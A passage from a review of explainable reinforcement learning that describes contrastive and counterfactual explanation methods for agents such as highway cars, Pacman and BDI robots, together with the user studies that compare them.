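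Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, also let the user propose an action or a sequence of actions. Their program simulates the agent's route and the user's, then explains the difference through separate models called influence predictors. Each predictor covers one source of reward or penalty, c, and learns from the agent's experience during training:

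U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

This resembles one head in reward decomposition, but the predictors are separate from the agent, so developers don't have to change how it makes decisions. The formula does not depend on the sign of r_c. A predictor for stairs therefore measures how strongly the danger of falling affects a state, and its values rise as the agent gets closer to the stairs.

The program averages each predictor's values along the two routes, ignores predictors whose averages barely differ and puts the rest into a sentence. In one example, the program explains that the agent goes down instead of up because it fears falling down the stairs if it goes up. "Fears" means only that the average for stairs is higher on the upward route.

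To test these explanations, Alabdulkarim and colleagues asked 81 people to predict whether an agent would go up or down to reach a green square. Some of the coloured objects on the way were dangerous, but participants didn't know which. The researchers decided which objects were dangerous only after each participant had made a first prediction, so that this prediction was always wrong. Participants then saw the correct answer, with one of three explanations or none, and made two more predictions.

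| Explanation | Both later predictions correct |
|---|---|
| Experiential explanation | 85.7% |
| Average action values for the two routes | 66.7% |
| Heat map of the agent's values across the grid | 63.2% |
| None | 55.0% |

The experiential explanations were significantly better than no explanation, but not significantly better than the action values or the heat map. Contrast alone probably doesn't explain the benefit, because the action values also compared the two routes and did about as well as the heat map. The experiential explanations may have helped because they named the dangerous objects, which participants had to know to predict the next move. Participants also rated these explanations as more understandable than the other two kinds, and gave them the highest average rating on every scale except trust.

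The predictors imitate the effects of training but don't choose the agent's actions, so they aren't guaranteed to be faithful. When Alabdulkarim and colleagues added up each action's positive influences and subtracted the negative ones, the agent had chosen the action with the highest total 72% of the time. This rose to 83% in states where at least one influence was strong. A user who asks about a decision with little at stake is therefore more likely to get an explanation that doesn't match the agent's choice.

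### When a program picks the alternative

Users can't always name an alternative, and a program that prepares explanations in advance has nobody to ask. COViz, a method from Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, uses the agent's second-best action instead. The name stands for "Counterfactual Outcome Visualization", although the results are contrasts in the sense used here. It works as follows:

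1. Run the agent in a simulator. At each state, save the situation and force the agent to take the action it ranks second.
2. Let the agent follow its own policy for k more steps, and record what happens.
3. Return to the saved state and let the agent take its preferred action.
4. Show the two futures in the same video, with a red rectangle for the car that took the other action.

A user can ask for this video at any state the agent visited. To make a summary, the program ranks the states by how far apart the two futures end:

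I(s) = |V(fact future) − V(foil future)|

V is the agent's estimate of how much reward it can still earn from the last state of each future. Amitai and colleagues ran 200 simulations of each agent with k set to 7, and kept the four highest-ranked states. If k is too small, the consequences of the choice don't have time to appear, and if it is too large, the ending depends mostly on later events.

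COViz forces only one action, so it fails when the agent can steer back afterwards. Suppose it makes the highway agent accelerate instead of moving right. If the right lane is still free on the next step, moving right will probably still have the highest value, so the agent will do it then. Several steps later, both cars are in the same lane, one slightly ahead of the other. The video shows two nearly identical drives and the score is close to 0, although the passenger may have had a good reason to ask.

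This problem affected some of the states that looked most important. When Amitai and colleagues chose states by the gap between action values, as HIGHLIGHTS does, they got states in which the agent had a strong incentive to return to its original path. Ranking states by the end of the two futures keeps such states out of a summary, but it doesn't help a passenger who asks about one particular lane change. Amitai and colleagues suggest forcing a sequence of actions instead, which is roughly what van der Waa and colleagues' fading bonus does. The problem is also smaller where a mistake is hard to undo, such as a frog jumping into a river, than where the agent can reverse it a second later, such as a car changing lanes.

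The videos show consequences but not why the agent prefers one to the other. In Amitai and colleagues' user studies, people identified an agent's priorities best when they saw the videos together with reward bars.

### Where two agents disagree

When a fleet manager chooses between two cars, each car is the foil for the other. The DISAGREEMENTS algorithm in *I Don't Think So* uses this contrast to show differences that separate summaries of the two cars can miss.

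One agent, the Leader, drives through a simulation. At every state, the program checks what the other agent, the Disagreer, would do. If the actions differ, the Disagreer takes over for a fixed number of steps, ten in the highway simulator. The program records where the Disagreer ends up, returns to the point of disagreement and lets the Leader continue. Afterwards the agents swap roles, because the Leader determines which situations arise. A cautious car might never get into the tight gaps where an aggressive one would behave differently.

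Two agents can disagree thousands of times, so the program has to rank the disagreements. It first rescales each agent's values to run from 0 to 1, since the agents may have learned on different scales. The value of a state is then the sum of the two agents' ratings, and the importance of a disagreement is the difference in value between the two final states. If the cars overtake a lorry on opposite sides and end up in the same place, the score is close to 0. Here are two other cases, with invented ratings:

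| Case | First car's final state | Second car's final state | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents prefer the first car's result | 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 | 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Each agent prefers its own result | 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 | 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2 | 0 |

If one car has gained speed and the other has kept a safe distance, each agent may rate its own result highly and the other's poorly. The ratings then cancel out and the summary omits the moment, even though that moment shows how the cars' priorities differ. The formula favours disagreements in which both agents rate the same result higher, so it should reveal differences in skill better than differences in preference.

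The two experiments in *I Don't Think So* fit this pattern, although they don't prove it. In the first, 74 people chose the better of two Frogger agents, drawn from three competent agents with average scores of 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. People who saw separate HIGHLIGHTS summaries often chose wrongly. Some thought the best agent was indecisive, apparently because one clip showed its frog hopping between logs. People who saw the agents' disagreements did significantly better on all three pairs.

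In the second experiment, 45 people watched highway agents with different rewards and judged which agent gave more priority to a goal, such as keeping its distance. Participants did significantly better with DISAGREEMENTS than with HIGHLIGHTS for only one pair of agents. Most of that advantage arose because every HIGHLIGHTS clip of the distance-keeping agent happened to show it in the right-hand lane. Participants' confidence and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the methods in either experiment.

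*Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) addresses priorities more directly. It collects disagreements in the same way but compares the two policies' preferences using the states they reach. A manager who wants to know which car is more cautious would find this more useful than a ranking based on the sum of both cars' ratings.

### Describing a policy through a familiar one

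Contrasts between policies can also be shorter than complete descriptions. For a driver who knows an older version of a car well, a description of the new version could read "same as before" wherever nothing has changed. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) tested whether such descriptions are easier to use than complete ones.

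Participants saw a maze on a 20 by 20 grid with some squares blocked. A player could move up, down, left or right, or stay put. Before using the contrastive explanations, participants memorised the policy of a player called Alice. She moves up if her vertical position is below 10 and down otherwise, and stays put if that move is blocked. When the researchers checked halfway through, 98% of participants could still apply this rule.

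Participants used a decision tree to predict what another player would do from a marked square. Every branch of the complete tree ended in an action, while the contrastive tree gave an action only where the player would act differently from Alice and otherwise said "same as Alice". The policies were randomly generated rules, and the trees reproduced them in at least 99% of the test states. Any difference in performance therefore came from the form of the explanation, not its accuracy.

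The researchers also controlled the size of the trees. Small trees had three levels of questions and four or five endings, and large trees had five levels and nine or ten endings. They chose policies that produced every combination of small or large complete trees with small or large contrastive trees. They told participants to put accuracy before speed and compared response times with each person's own average.

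Of 87 people recruited online, 36 failed the practice questions twice and were excluded. The results therefore come from people who could learn to read a decision tree fairly quickly, which many ordinary users may not be able to do.

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Faster | Felt easier | Correct answers (complete, contrastive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | No significant difference | Complete | 86%, 80% |
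| Small | Large | Complete | Complete | 83%, 72% |
| Large | Small | No significant difference | No significant difference | 84%, 92% |
| Large | Large | Complete | No significant difference | 90%, 80% |

None of the differences in accuracy was significant. People were faster with complete explanations, found them easier, or both, whenever these were no larger than the contrastive ones. Contrastive explanations never had a significant advantage, even when they had half as many endings to read.

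Narayanan and colleagues suggest that remembering Alice's policy may have taken extra effort. A participant who reached "same as Alice" still had to recall her rule, check the player's height in the maze and see whether the next square was blocked. A complete tree gave the action directly. The researchers expect contrastive trees to compare better when a complete tree is too large to understand, but they did not test such large trees because both kinds had to fit on a screen.

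### Contrast as a filter

Contrastive explanations did better in a study of agents that follow explicit goals. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) deals with programs built from beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI). A programmer writes down the agent's goals, ways to achieve each one and the conditions for using them. An explanation can therefore refer to the agent's real reasons, which don't have to be inferred from a neural network.

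In Winikoff's example, an agent wants coffee. It can get free but poor coffee from a kitchen, which requires a staff card, better coffee from a colleague called Ann if she is in her office, or good but expensive coffee from a shop. The agent fetches its own staff card and goes to the kitchen. If someone asks why it fetched its own card, the complete explanation has six parts:

- it wants coffee from the kitchen;
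- it has its own card;
- a staff card is available;
- Ann is not in her office;
- it prefers its own card to a colleague's;
- it prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If the person asks why the agent fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, only two parts of the explanation remain, that the agent has its own card and that it prefers to use it. The agent would have gone to the kitchen with either card, so its reasons for going there don't explain the choice between them. The program finds the point where the routes to the two actions divide and removes the reasons that apply only before that point.

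Winikoff generated 1,000 random sets of goals and plans to measure how much shorter contrastive explanations are than complete ones. Once the complete explanations had more than ten parts, the typical contrastive explanation hardly grew, so the difference in length increased with the complexity of the agent's reasoning.

Winikoff then analysed 104 responses from an online experiment. Participants read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a drone helping with search and rescue. One group received complete explanations, another contrastive ones, and a third none.

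People trusted both machines significantly more with contrastive explanations than with complete ones. On a five-point scale, median trust was 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone, compared with 3 to 3.2 for complete explanations. People with contrastive explanations said they understood the system better in only one of the six scenarios, and were more confident that it had done the right thing in only two. Their ratings of the explanations' quality did not differ significantly in any scenario.

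Neither contrastive nor complete explanations produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who read complete explanations were less confident that the machine had acted correctly than people who were given none. Winikoff suggests that explanations that are too long or complex may reduce trust and confidence. Contrastive explanations avoided this drop, but they did not significantly increase confidence.

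At the end, all the participants compared the two kinds of explanation side by side. They preferred the contrastive version in two scenarios and the complete version in two others, and had no significant preference in the remaining two. The wording helps to explain this pattern. When the robot mixed the ingredients by hand, the contrastive explanation was that it had no mixer. The complete version added that the robot wanted to make pancake mix and pancakes. People could have guessed this, and they preferred the shorter explanation.

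When the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, however, the contrastive explanation was only that it had a spatula. The program had contrasted this action with tossing the pancake in the air, so it left out the fact that the first side was ready, which was equally a reason to toss it. Winikoff thinks many participants may not have had tossing in mind. If they were wondering why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment, the explanation omitted the reason they were looking for.

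A similar mistake may have happened with the drone, which had agreed to guide a rescuer but flew towards a charging station because its battery was low. The contrastive explanation was that it flew towards the station instead of charging because it had not yet arrived. That is true, but someone would more naturally ask why the drone had stopped helping the rescuer, and only the complete explanation included the low battery. People again preferred the complete explanation. Yet the spatula and charging scenarios were also the only two in which complete explanations left people less confident in the machine than no explanation did.

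### Whose alternative, and what counts as better

The results of Winikoff and of Narayanan and colleagues conflict less than they seem to. Winikoff's contrastive explanations were also shorter, so the higher trust could have come from their length rather than the contrast. Only Narayanan and colleagues compared the two forms at equal sizes, and they found no advantage for contrast. The two studies used different agents and measures, but together they suggest that contrast helps mainly by letting an explanation leave things out. The reader gains nothing from considering an alternative if the explanation leaves out little, and a short explanation is useless if it omits what the reader needs.

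The experiments also measured different things. Narayanan and colleagues asked participants to predict actions, while Winikoff asked participants to rate their trust and understanding but didn't test their understanding. Both of Winikoff's machines behaved sensibly, so more trust was appropriate. The experiment didn't show whether a short contrastive explanation would also increase trust in a machine that had made a mistake. Such an increase would be a serious drawback for a driver who may have to override the agent.

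The source of the foil matters just as much. Narayanan and colleagues supplied Alice as the foil, but participants had learned her policy only for the experiment and had no reason to expect another player to follow it. Winikoff's program chose its own foil, tossing the pancake. In two other cases, the foil was already relevant to the person, and the explanations improved performance on at least one task in each. The first explanation in Alabdulkarim and colleagues' study compared the agent's route with the one the participant had just predicted. In the other case, a manager who watches two cars act differently has to choose between them anyway.

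When people don't state a foil, others have to infer it. *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) gives the example of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who supposedly said he robbed banks because that was where the money was. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed anything at all.

Besch and Gerstenberg tested how people infer the foil with 200 participants and 15 short stories. In one version of a story, Frank wants cooler air, Sally opens a window, and somebody asks why. One group chose which of three possible contrasts the questioner meant. Other groups judged what might happen next before learning the outcome, which alternative was most similar to what happened, or what could have happened instead.

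| Judgment | Correlation with the chosen foil |
|---|---|
| What could happen next | 0.58 |
| What is closest to what happened | 0.62 |
| What could have happened instead | 0.82 |

The outcome changes which alternatives seem relevant. Before Sally acts, a reader might expect Frank to do something about the heat. Once she has opened the window, the reader would naturally ask why she didn't turn on the air conditioning, which would have worked better. To guess a passenger's foil, a program would therefore have to consider what the passenger, having seen the car move, thinks was possible, as well as what the passenger expected beforehand.

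Language models might be able to infer the foil, but those in the study were unreliable. Llama-3.1-70B's most frequent choice matched people's in 12 of the 15 stories, and GPT-5.2's in 10. Two much smaller models matched in 6 and 5, about as many as expected from random guessing. Besch and Gerstenberg also told participants to assume that the questioner knew everything they knew. A passenger and a car usually have different information, which makes the foil harder to infer.

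COViz uses the agent's values to pick the second-best action, which may not be the foil a passenger has in mind based on their mental model of the agent. The two may often coincide if the passenger understands the agent well. They are most likely to differ when the passenger misunderstands the agent, which is also when the passenger most needs an explanation. For example, the highway agent's second choice is to accelerate, but a nervous passenger may have expected it to slow down. Explaining why it didn't accelerate wouldn't tell the passenger why it didn't slow down.

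Winikoff recommends letting users specify the foil. When they don't, his program considers every possible alternative and keeps any reason relevant to at least one of them. This is safer than guessing a single foil but makes the explanation longer. A system could also predict the foil from the choices people make in similar situations. A driver with two seconds to decide whether to take the wheel has no time to type a question, so the system would have to guess the foil.

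## Counterfactual situations: what would have changed the agent's action

A counterfactual explanation describes how a different situation would have changed the agent's action, rather than comparing actions within the same situation. For example, a passenger might learn that the car would have accelerated if a lorry had been blocking the right lane. Choosing which different situation to describe is hard because the agent accelerates in many situations, most of which have little in common with the present one.

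### The nearest state with a different action

A program that looks for such a change starts with the real state s and a foil action a′. It needs a state s′ that is close to s and in which the agent takes a′. This usually means minimizing a cost of the form

cost(s′) = distance(s, s′) + λ × penalty

The penalty is 1 if the agent doesn't take a′ in s′ and 0 if it does, and λ is the penalty's weight. Suppose the foil is accelerating and λ is 10 (the distances are invented).

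| Changed situation | Distance | Agent's action | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | Move right | 10 |
| The car ahead is slightly further away | 1 | Move right | 11 |
| A lorry is alongside in the right lane | 2 | Accelerate | 2 |
| The agent's car is already in the right lane | 4 | Accelerate | 4 |

The search returns the counterfactual with the lorry. But if the nearest lorry is two kilometres behind, no one on the road could get it there in the next few seconds. The search counts being in the right lane as a larger change, yet the car can get there with a single lane change. *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) describes this as a general problem for agents, since two states with similar descriptions can be many actions apart and two that look different can be only a few apart.

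Images bring another problem, because an agent may favour another action after pixel changes that are too small to see, as Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) point out in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*. The changed image would be very close to the original but would explain nothing.

### Redrawing the game screen

Olson and colleagues therefore trained a generative model, a network that produces new images, to redraw Atari screens. One part compresses a frame into 16 numbers, and training removes any information about the agent's action from these numbers. Another part redraws the frame from the 16 numbers and the agent's probabilities for each action. Anything in the picture that bears on the action must come from the probabilities, so changing them changes the picture.

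Setting the probability of the foil to 100% tends to produce poor pictures, because the agent rarely has such probabilities. The program instead searches a compressed version of the agent's internal representation for the point z that minimizes

‖z − z₀‖² + log(1 − π(z, a′))

Here z₀ represents the real frame and π(z, a′) is the probability of the foil at z. The second term falls as the foil becomes more likely, so it serves as the penalty. The program then redraws the frame using the probabilities at z. In one Space Invaders example, the agent moves left and shoots, but it would have moved right if one alien had been missing. Some redrawn frames are wrong, such as one from the submarine game Seaquest that shows the player's submarine twice.

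To test the pictures, Olson and colleagues asked 60 people who were not experts in machine learning to watch two Space Invaders agents with almost equal scores and say which one was malfunctioning. The malfunctioning agent could not see its own ship, because the researchers had hidden it. Participants then studied ten decisions by each agent and answered again. For each decision, they saw the real frame, a second frame and a map of the differences. The second frame was a redrawn version of the first for half the participants, and for the rest it was the most similar real frame, out of 25 million, in which the agent had acted differently.

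| Changed frames | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Redrawn | 57% | 90% |
| Real frames from other moments | 63% | 47% |

The drop in the second group was not significant. In the first group, nobody could name the exact flaw beforehand, but 60% could afterwards. The flawed agent's ship never moved in the redrawn frames, which was the clue to the flaw. Real frames often differed from the original in many ways at once, sometimes including the ship's position, and this hid the clue. The comparison somewhat favoured the redrawn frames, because Olson and colleagues adjusted the method for the flawed agent to make the changes easier to see.

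An object that never changes is enough to reveal this kind of flaw, even if the pictures are otherwise wrong, as they often were. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) fed redrawn frames back to several agents. When the frames came from Olson and colleagues' method, the agents took the intended action only 17% to 28% of the time.

Huber and colleagues' own method is based on networks that turn horses into zebras while leaving the background unchanged. It treats each action as a category of frame, so it might turn a frame in which Pacman goes left into one in which he goes right. A second network learns to detect generated frames and to predict the agent's action from a frame, and the first network learns to generate frames that the second classifies as real and assigns to the intended action. Translating a generated frame back to its original category must also restore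 the original frame, which discourages unnecessary changes. The method raised the success rate to between 46% and 70%. A caption such as "here Pacman would have gone right" would still often be false, although a program could catch the errors by running the agent on each generated frame.

Huber and colleagues then tested whether people could work out the strategies of three Pacman agents. The agents' rewards favoured eating blue ghosts, eating power pills or staying alive. For each agent, participants saw five decisions and picked the objects that mattered most to its strategy, earning a point if they were right. The analysis covered 81 people.

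| Explanation | Average score (out of 3) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.80 |
| Olson and colleagues' pictures | 1.18 |
| Huber and colleagues' pictures | 1.65 |

The new pictures were significantly better than either alternative. But neither kind of picture helped participants choose which agent would score more points or survive longer. Huber and colleagues suggest that this choice also requires knowledge of the game. An aggressive agent can score many points by eating ghosts, but many people assume that an agent that survives longer will score more. Participants with the new pictures were no more satisfied than those without explanations, and some complained about visual errors.

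### RACCER: states the agent could reach

RACCER, short for "Reachable and Certain Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning", doesn't draw a new state. It searches for a sequence of actions A that leads from the real state to one in which the agent takes the foil. Gajcin and Dusparic score each sequence by

L = αR + βF + γS

R is the number of actions, scaled to between 0 and 1. F is 1 minus the probability that the agent would choose those actions itself, calculated from the same shares as SARFA. S is 1 minus the probability that the agent takes the foil at the end. The program estimates this probability by replaying the sequence ten times. Lower is better for all three, and α, β and γ are weights.

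Suppose the limit is 20 actions and every weight is 1. Moving right is one action, so R is 0.05. The agent's share for moving right is 0.73, so F is 0.27. If the agent then accelerates in nine of ten replays, S is 0.1 and L is 0.42. The car could also slow down twice so that a faster vehicle fills the gap on the right, but the agent almost never slows down here, so F would be about 1. That sequence would score worse than moving right even if it always ended in acceleration.

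The program builds a tree of possible futures, searching the promising branches more, and selects the best state in which the agent takes the foil (the alternative action being asked about). In the example, it would explain that the car will accelerate once it is in the right lane. This tells the passenger what to expect but leaves out the lorry, and mentioning the lorry would better explain when the agent stays put. Preferring the agent's usual actions keeps the explanation representative, but it can steer the search away from unusual situations that a supervisor needs to know about.

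Gajcin and Dusparic tested RACCER in a small grid where an agent must shoot a dragon and can walk around obstacles or chop them down. Of 153 people recruited, 121 passed the attention checks. They saw examples from RACCER or from Huber and colleagues' method, then predicted the agent's actions in new states without explanations. Those who had seen RACCER's examples predicted correctly 76.19% of the time, compared with 70.94% for the others (p = 0.0185).

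The difference may be due to the accuracy of the examples rather than their reachability. In separate tests on the same grid, all of RACCER's states led to the intended action, but only 58% of the generated states did. The study also had no group without explanations. RACCER didn't help people choose between an agent that saved costs and one that saved time. They were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

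Reachability matters most to someone who wants to bring about the changed situation, and generated states are often hard to reach. Gajcin (2025), in *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, searched for a sequence of actions leading to each generated state in two small grids and found one less than 5% of the time. The tree search could take an hour to explain one decision in a highway simulator, so Gajcin developed two faster versions that repeatedly combine and alter promising action sequences. One searches for changes in the agent's future, and the other searches for what the agent would have had to do differently in the past.

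Even these methods are slow. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) compared the methods on an agent that moves bicycles between five docking stations.

| Method | Plausible states | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Generative model | 82% | Under a millisecond |
| RACCER, tree search | 100% | 191 seconds |
| RACCER, future changes | 100% | 35 seconds |
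| RACCER, past changes | 100% | 71 seconds |

A counterfactual state is implausible if, for example, it has more bicycles at a station than the station can hold. The generative model could produce states quickly only after more than half a day of training, and those states differed from the real ones in over two thirds of their features, so it is hard to tell which change mattered. Waiting 35 seconds for a sound explanation is acceptable for a fleet manager reviewing yesterday's drives, but too long for a driver who may need to take over.

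### What the world should have looked like

Someone whose robot has just failed usually knows what they expected it to do. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) works backwards from that expected action. The agent already has a world model, a network that predicts how the scene will look after an action. The paper adds a reverse world model, trained on the same recordings in reverse order, which predicts how the scene looked before an action. The forward model predicts the result of the expected action, and from that result the reverse model reconstructs the scene that should have come before the action.

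Singh and colleagues tested this with 70 people and a simulated robot that made coffee from ingredients such as lava. In each of four scenarios, the researchers changed something in the robot's surroundings, and participants had to identify the cause of its failure. They chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess would be right about 6% of the time. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with a picture of the scene the robot should have been in.

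| What the researchers did | With pictures | Without pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Removed a non-essential object | 27.03% | 3.03% |
| Moved an essential object | 86.49% | 33.33% |
| Obstructed an essential object | 62.16% | 27.27% |
| Removed an essential object | 83.78% | 42.42% |
| All scenarios | 64.86% | 26.52% |

All the differences were significant. People shown the pictures also reported less mental effort and took about as long as the others. They were more satisfied and trusted the agent more, even though they had only seen it fail.

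The task suited the method unusually well. Singh and colleagues trained the agents in surroundings where nothing moved, so that small changes would make them fail. The scene such an agent expects is close to a picture of the room before anyone changed it, so participants could find the cause of a failure by comparing two pictures. A snapshot of the original room might have worked as well, but the study didn't include one. For an agent trained in varied surroundings, there would be no single layout to reconstruct. Training the reverse model also doesn't involve checking whether the agent would take the expected action in the reconstructed scene.

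### When the action is a dose

An agent that controls insulin doesn't choose from a short list. Its action is a dose, which can take any value in a range. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, keep the starting situation and vary the doses. Their method looks for the smallest change to a sequence of doses that would have earned more reward, where the size of the change is

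D = Σ |a − a′| / (|a| + δ)

At each step, a is the original dose, a′ is the new one, and δ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Raising a dose by 0.02 units adds about 0.2 to D if the original dose was 0.10 units, but only about 0.02 if it was 1.00. In one example, an hour of treatment earned a reward of 12.8, and the best alternative earned 13.7 with a D of 1.13. The alternative also followed a fixed rule to give 0.03 units whenever blood glucose was below 100 mg/dL.

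Unlike the other methods, this one shows a doctor which doses would have worked better, but not what would have made the agent choose them. In this report's terms, it is a contrastive explanation in which the program computes the foil. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) had done something similar for agents with a fixed list of actions, allowing at most k changes to the original sequence of actions. *TalkToAgent* lets users describe the alternative in words, such as a simple controller that switches between two settings, and a language model writes the code to simulate it.

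Dong and colleagues tested their method only in simulators. On a spacecraft-landing task, it found at least one better sequence in 81% of cases. Rerunning the original policy did so in 61%, which makes the 81% less impressive. Neither figure measures whether a doctor or an engineer would make better decisions with the result.

### Changes that make no difference

Semifactual explanations describe changes that would have left the action the same, such as "even if the car ahead had been twice as far away, the agent would still have moved right". A search for semifactuals therefore favours surprising changes over small ones. A semifactual and a counterfactual together can narrow down where behaviour changes. If the highway agent would still move right with a lorry 60 metres behind in the lane to its right, but not with one 30 metres behind, its action changes somewhere between those two distances.

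*Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin, Jeromela and Dusparic, 2024) presents two methods for producing semifactuals for agents and reports a test of them with 90 people in the dragon grid. Participants saw nine examples and then predicted actions in new states. They were right 77.58% of the time after examples about the agent's future, 75.00% after examples about its past, and 68.62% after examples from a method adapted from classifiers. None of the differences was significant.

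Because all three groups saw semifactuals, this null result shows only that the new methods had no detectable advantage over the old one, not that semifactuals are useless. The evidence for semifactuals comes from people's opinions about loan decisions. In *The Utility of "Even if..." Semifactual Explanation to Optimise Positive Outcomes* (2023), participants rated semifactuals as more useful than counterfactuals when the bank had approved the loan. A successful applicant has little reason to ask how to get a different result, and the same may be true of a passenger whose car has just made a sensible lane change.

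### The boundary without the aim

A counterfactual state shows one point where an agent's behaviour changes, and a developer can check this by putting the agent in that state. It can also suggest a correction. If the highway agent would have braked for a pedestrian only on a marked crossing, the developer knows to add scenes with pedestrians away from marked crossings to its training. The user of a household robot can't retrain it but may be able to put back an object whose absence changed the robot's action.

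An agent's aim is harder to learn from a counterfactual. The two cars described earlier both change lanes because of a slow car ahead, one to keep its distance and the other to overtake. Without the slow car, both would have stayed in their lane, so the nearest counterfactual is the same for both. If traffic in the right lane had been even slower, the cautious car might still have moved over, while the other would have had no reason to. That change could distinguish the two cars, but a program that looks for the smallest change wouldn't necessarily choose it, and a passenger would ask about it only if they already suspected the difference.

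## Experiments that compare or combine explanation types

Most of the experiments described so far compared one kind of explanation with no explanation or with another of the same kind. Their agents, tasks and participants differed, so their scores don't show whether a fleet manager would learn more from reward bars or from a behaviour summary. Several other studies tested different kinds of explanation under the same conditions, and most also tested whether two kinds work better together.

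### Saliency maps and reward bars

An experiment with 124 students compared saliency maps with reward bars. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reported the main results. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) added an analysis of mental effort and how the students made their predictions.

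The researchers built a small strategy game in which the agent controls a tank and must attack something in one of the four quadrants around it. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points when it or its allies take damage. The students, none of whom had taken a course in AI, predicted what the agent would attack at each of 14 decisions and then saw what it did. One group saw nothing else, while the others also saw saliency maps, reward bars or both. At the end, all the students described how the agent made decisions. The researchers scored these descriptions against four main ideas, including the agent's aim of maximizing its score and its preference for large, healthy targets.

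Only the students who had seen both saliency maps and reward bars described the agent significantly better than those who had seen no explanation (p = 0.005). It is less clear which explanation caused the improvement. Students who had seen reward bars, with or without saliency maps, scored significantly higher than those who had not (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

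The explanations also helped people notice different things. During training, the agent sometimes acted at random and hit its allies, and its action values still included large penalties for this. The penalties were misleading because the trained agent attacked allies only when it had no other target. All eight students who noticed the penalties had seen reward bars, which is unlikely to be a coincidence because only half of all participants had seen them. Of the fifteen students who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was close to destruction, ten had seen saliency maps, but that could easily be chance.

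Students who had seen reward bars reported significantly higher mental demand than those who had seen only saliency maps (p = 0.007). The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined, although the limit was at least eight minutes per decision. That group had four rows of saliency maps to study, whereas the group with maps alone had one, so the result may exaggerate the burden of combining explanations.

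How accurately students predicted the agent's actions depended more on the situation than on the explanation. In four of the 14 decisions, at least 75% of the students without explanations were right. In three others, the students with both explanations did worst and those with none did best. Some students with both explanations tried to take everything they had seen into account. In one of these decisions, a student with no explanation simply expected the agent to attack the enemy with the least health, which was correct.

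Reward bars seemed to help in three decisions involving enemy tanks. The agent ignored tanks when it had another enemy to attack, and none of its six kinds of reward was for damaging a tank. In the hardest of these decisions, 77% of all students predicted wrongly. Many expected the agent to attack a tank because the tank was weak or threatened an ally. Most of those who predicted correctly had seen reward bars.

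Across all 14 decisions, however, Anderson and colleagues found it unclear whether the bars helped people predict actions. Students who had seen bars often tried to work out what the next bars would look like. Those who had seen only bars also referred to the current state of the game less often than any other group, so the bars may have distracted them from it. In an earlier study, *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), Iyer and colleagues found that people predicted a Pacman agent's behaviour equally well from saliency maps and from plain screenshots.

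### Choosing moments and explaining them

A behaviour summary can include an explanation of each moment it shows. In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020) tested whether it matters more to choose good moments or to add saliency maps to them. They divided 134 people recruited online into four groups, who saw either random clips or clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, with or without a green saliency map over the video.

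The clips came from three Pacman agents. One learned from the usual game score, one received rewards only for eating power pills, and one received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it. Participants picked the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy and described the strategy in their own words. For each pair of agents, they also chose the one they would want to play on their behalf.

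Among people who saw no maps, those who saw clips of chosen moments picked the better agent 70% of the time, compared with 54% for those who saw random clips (p = 0.014; chance is 50%). Those who saw the chosen clips also scored higher on average at identifying the important objects (2.5 compared with 1.5, p = 0.008). Among people who saw maps, the chosen clips again improved the object scores, but the difference in picking the better agent was not significant.

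The saliency maps did not significantly improve participants' results on any of these tasks. The closest to a significant improvement was with random clips, where participants picked the better agent 65% of the time with maps and 54% without (p = 0.062). With the same clips, though, the average object score was 0.73 with maps and 1.5 without. Huber and colleagues tested only for improvement, so it is unclear whether this drop was due to chance.

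Participants may not have used the maps much. Fewer than a third of their justifications for answers about strategy mentioned the green highlighting, and some participants found it hard to follow in a moving video. In pilot studies, some people also misread the maps. They thought an agent was good if its highlights were widely spread, because it seemed to be considering more information, when in fact it had not yet learned which information mattered. More encouragingly, people with maps noticed more often that the agents relied mainly on the area around Pacman.

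Septon and colleagues ran a similar experiment with reward bars instead of saliency maps. They analysed answers from 127 people who judged highway agents and 159 who judged Pacman agents. Participants saw either moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS or a random sample of moments, which mostly contains common situations. For each pair of rewards, such as those for speed and for driving in the right-hand lane, participants said which the agent prioritised or whether it was indifferent.

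In both environments, people with reward bars did significantly better than people without them, whichever moments they saw. They did so despite seeing less of the agent's behaviour, because the bars came with still images while the other groups watched short videos. HIGHLIGHTS was better than a random sample for people without bars, but only in Pacman (p = 0.002). For people with bars, the choice of moments made no significant difference overall.

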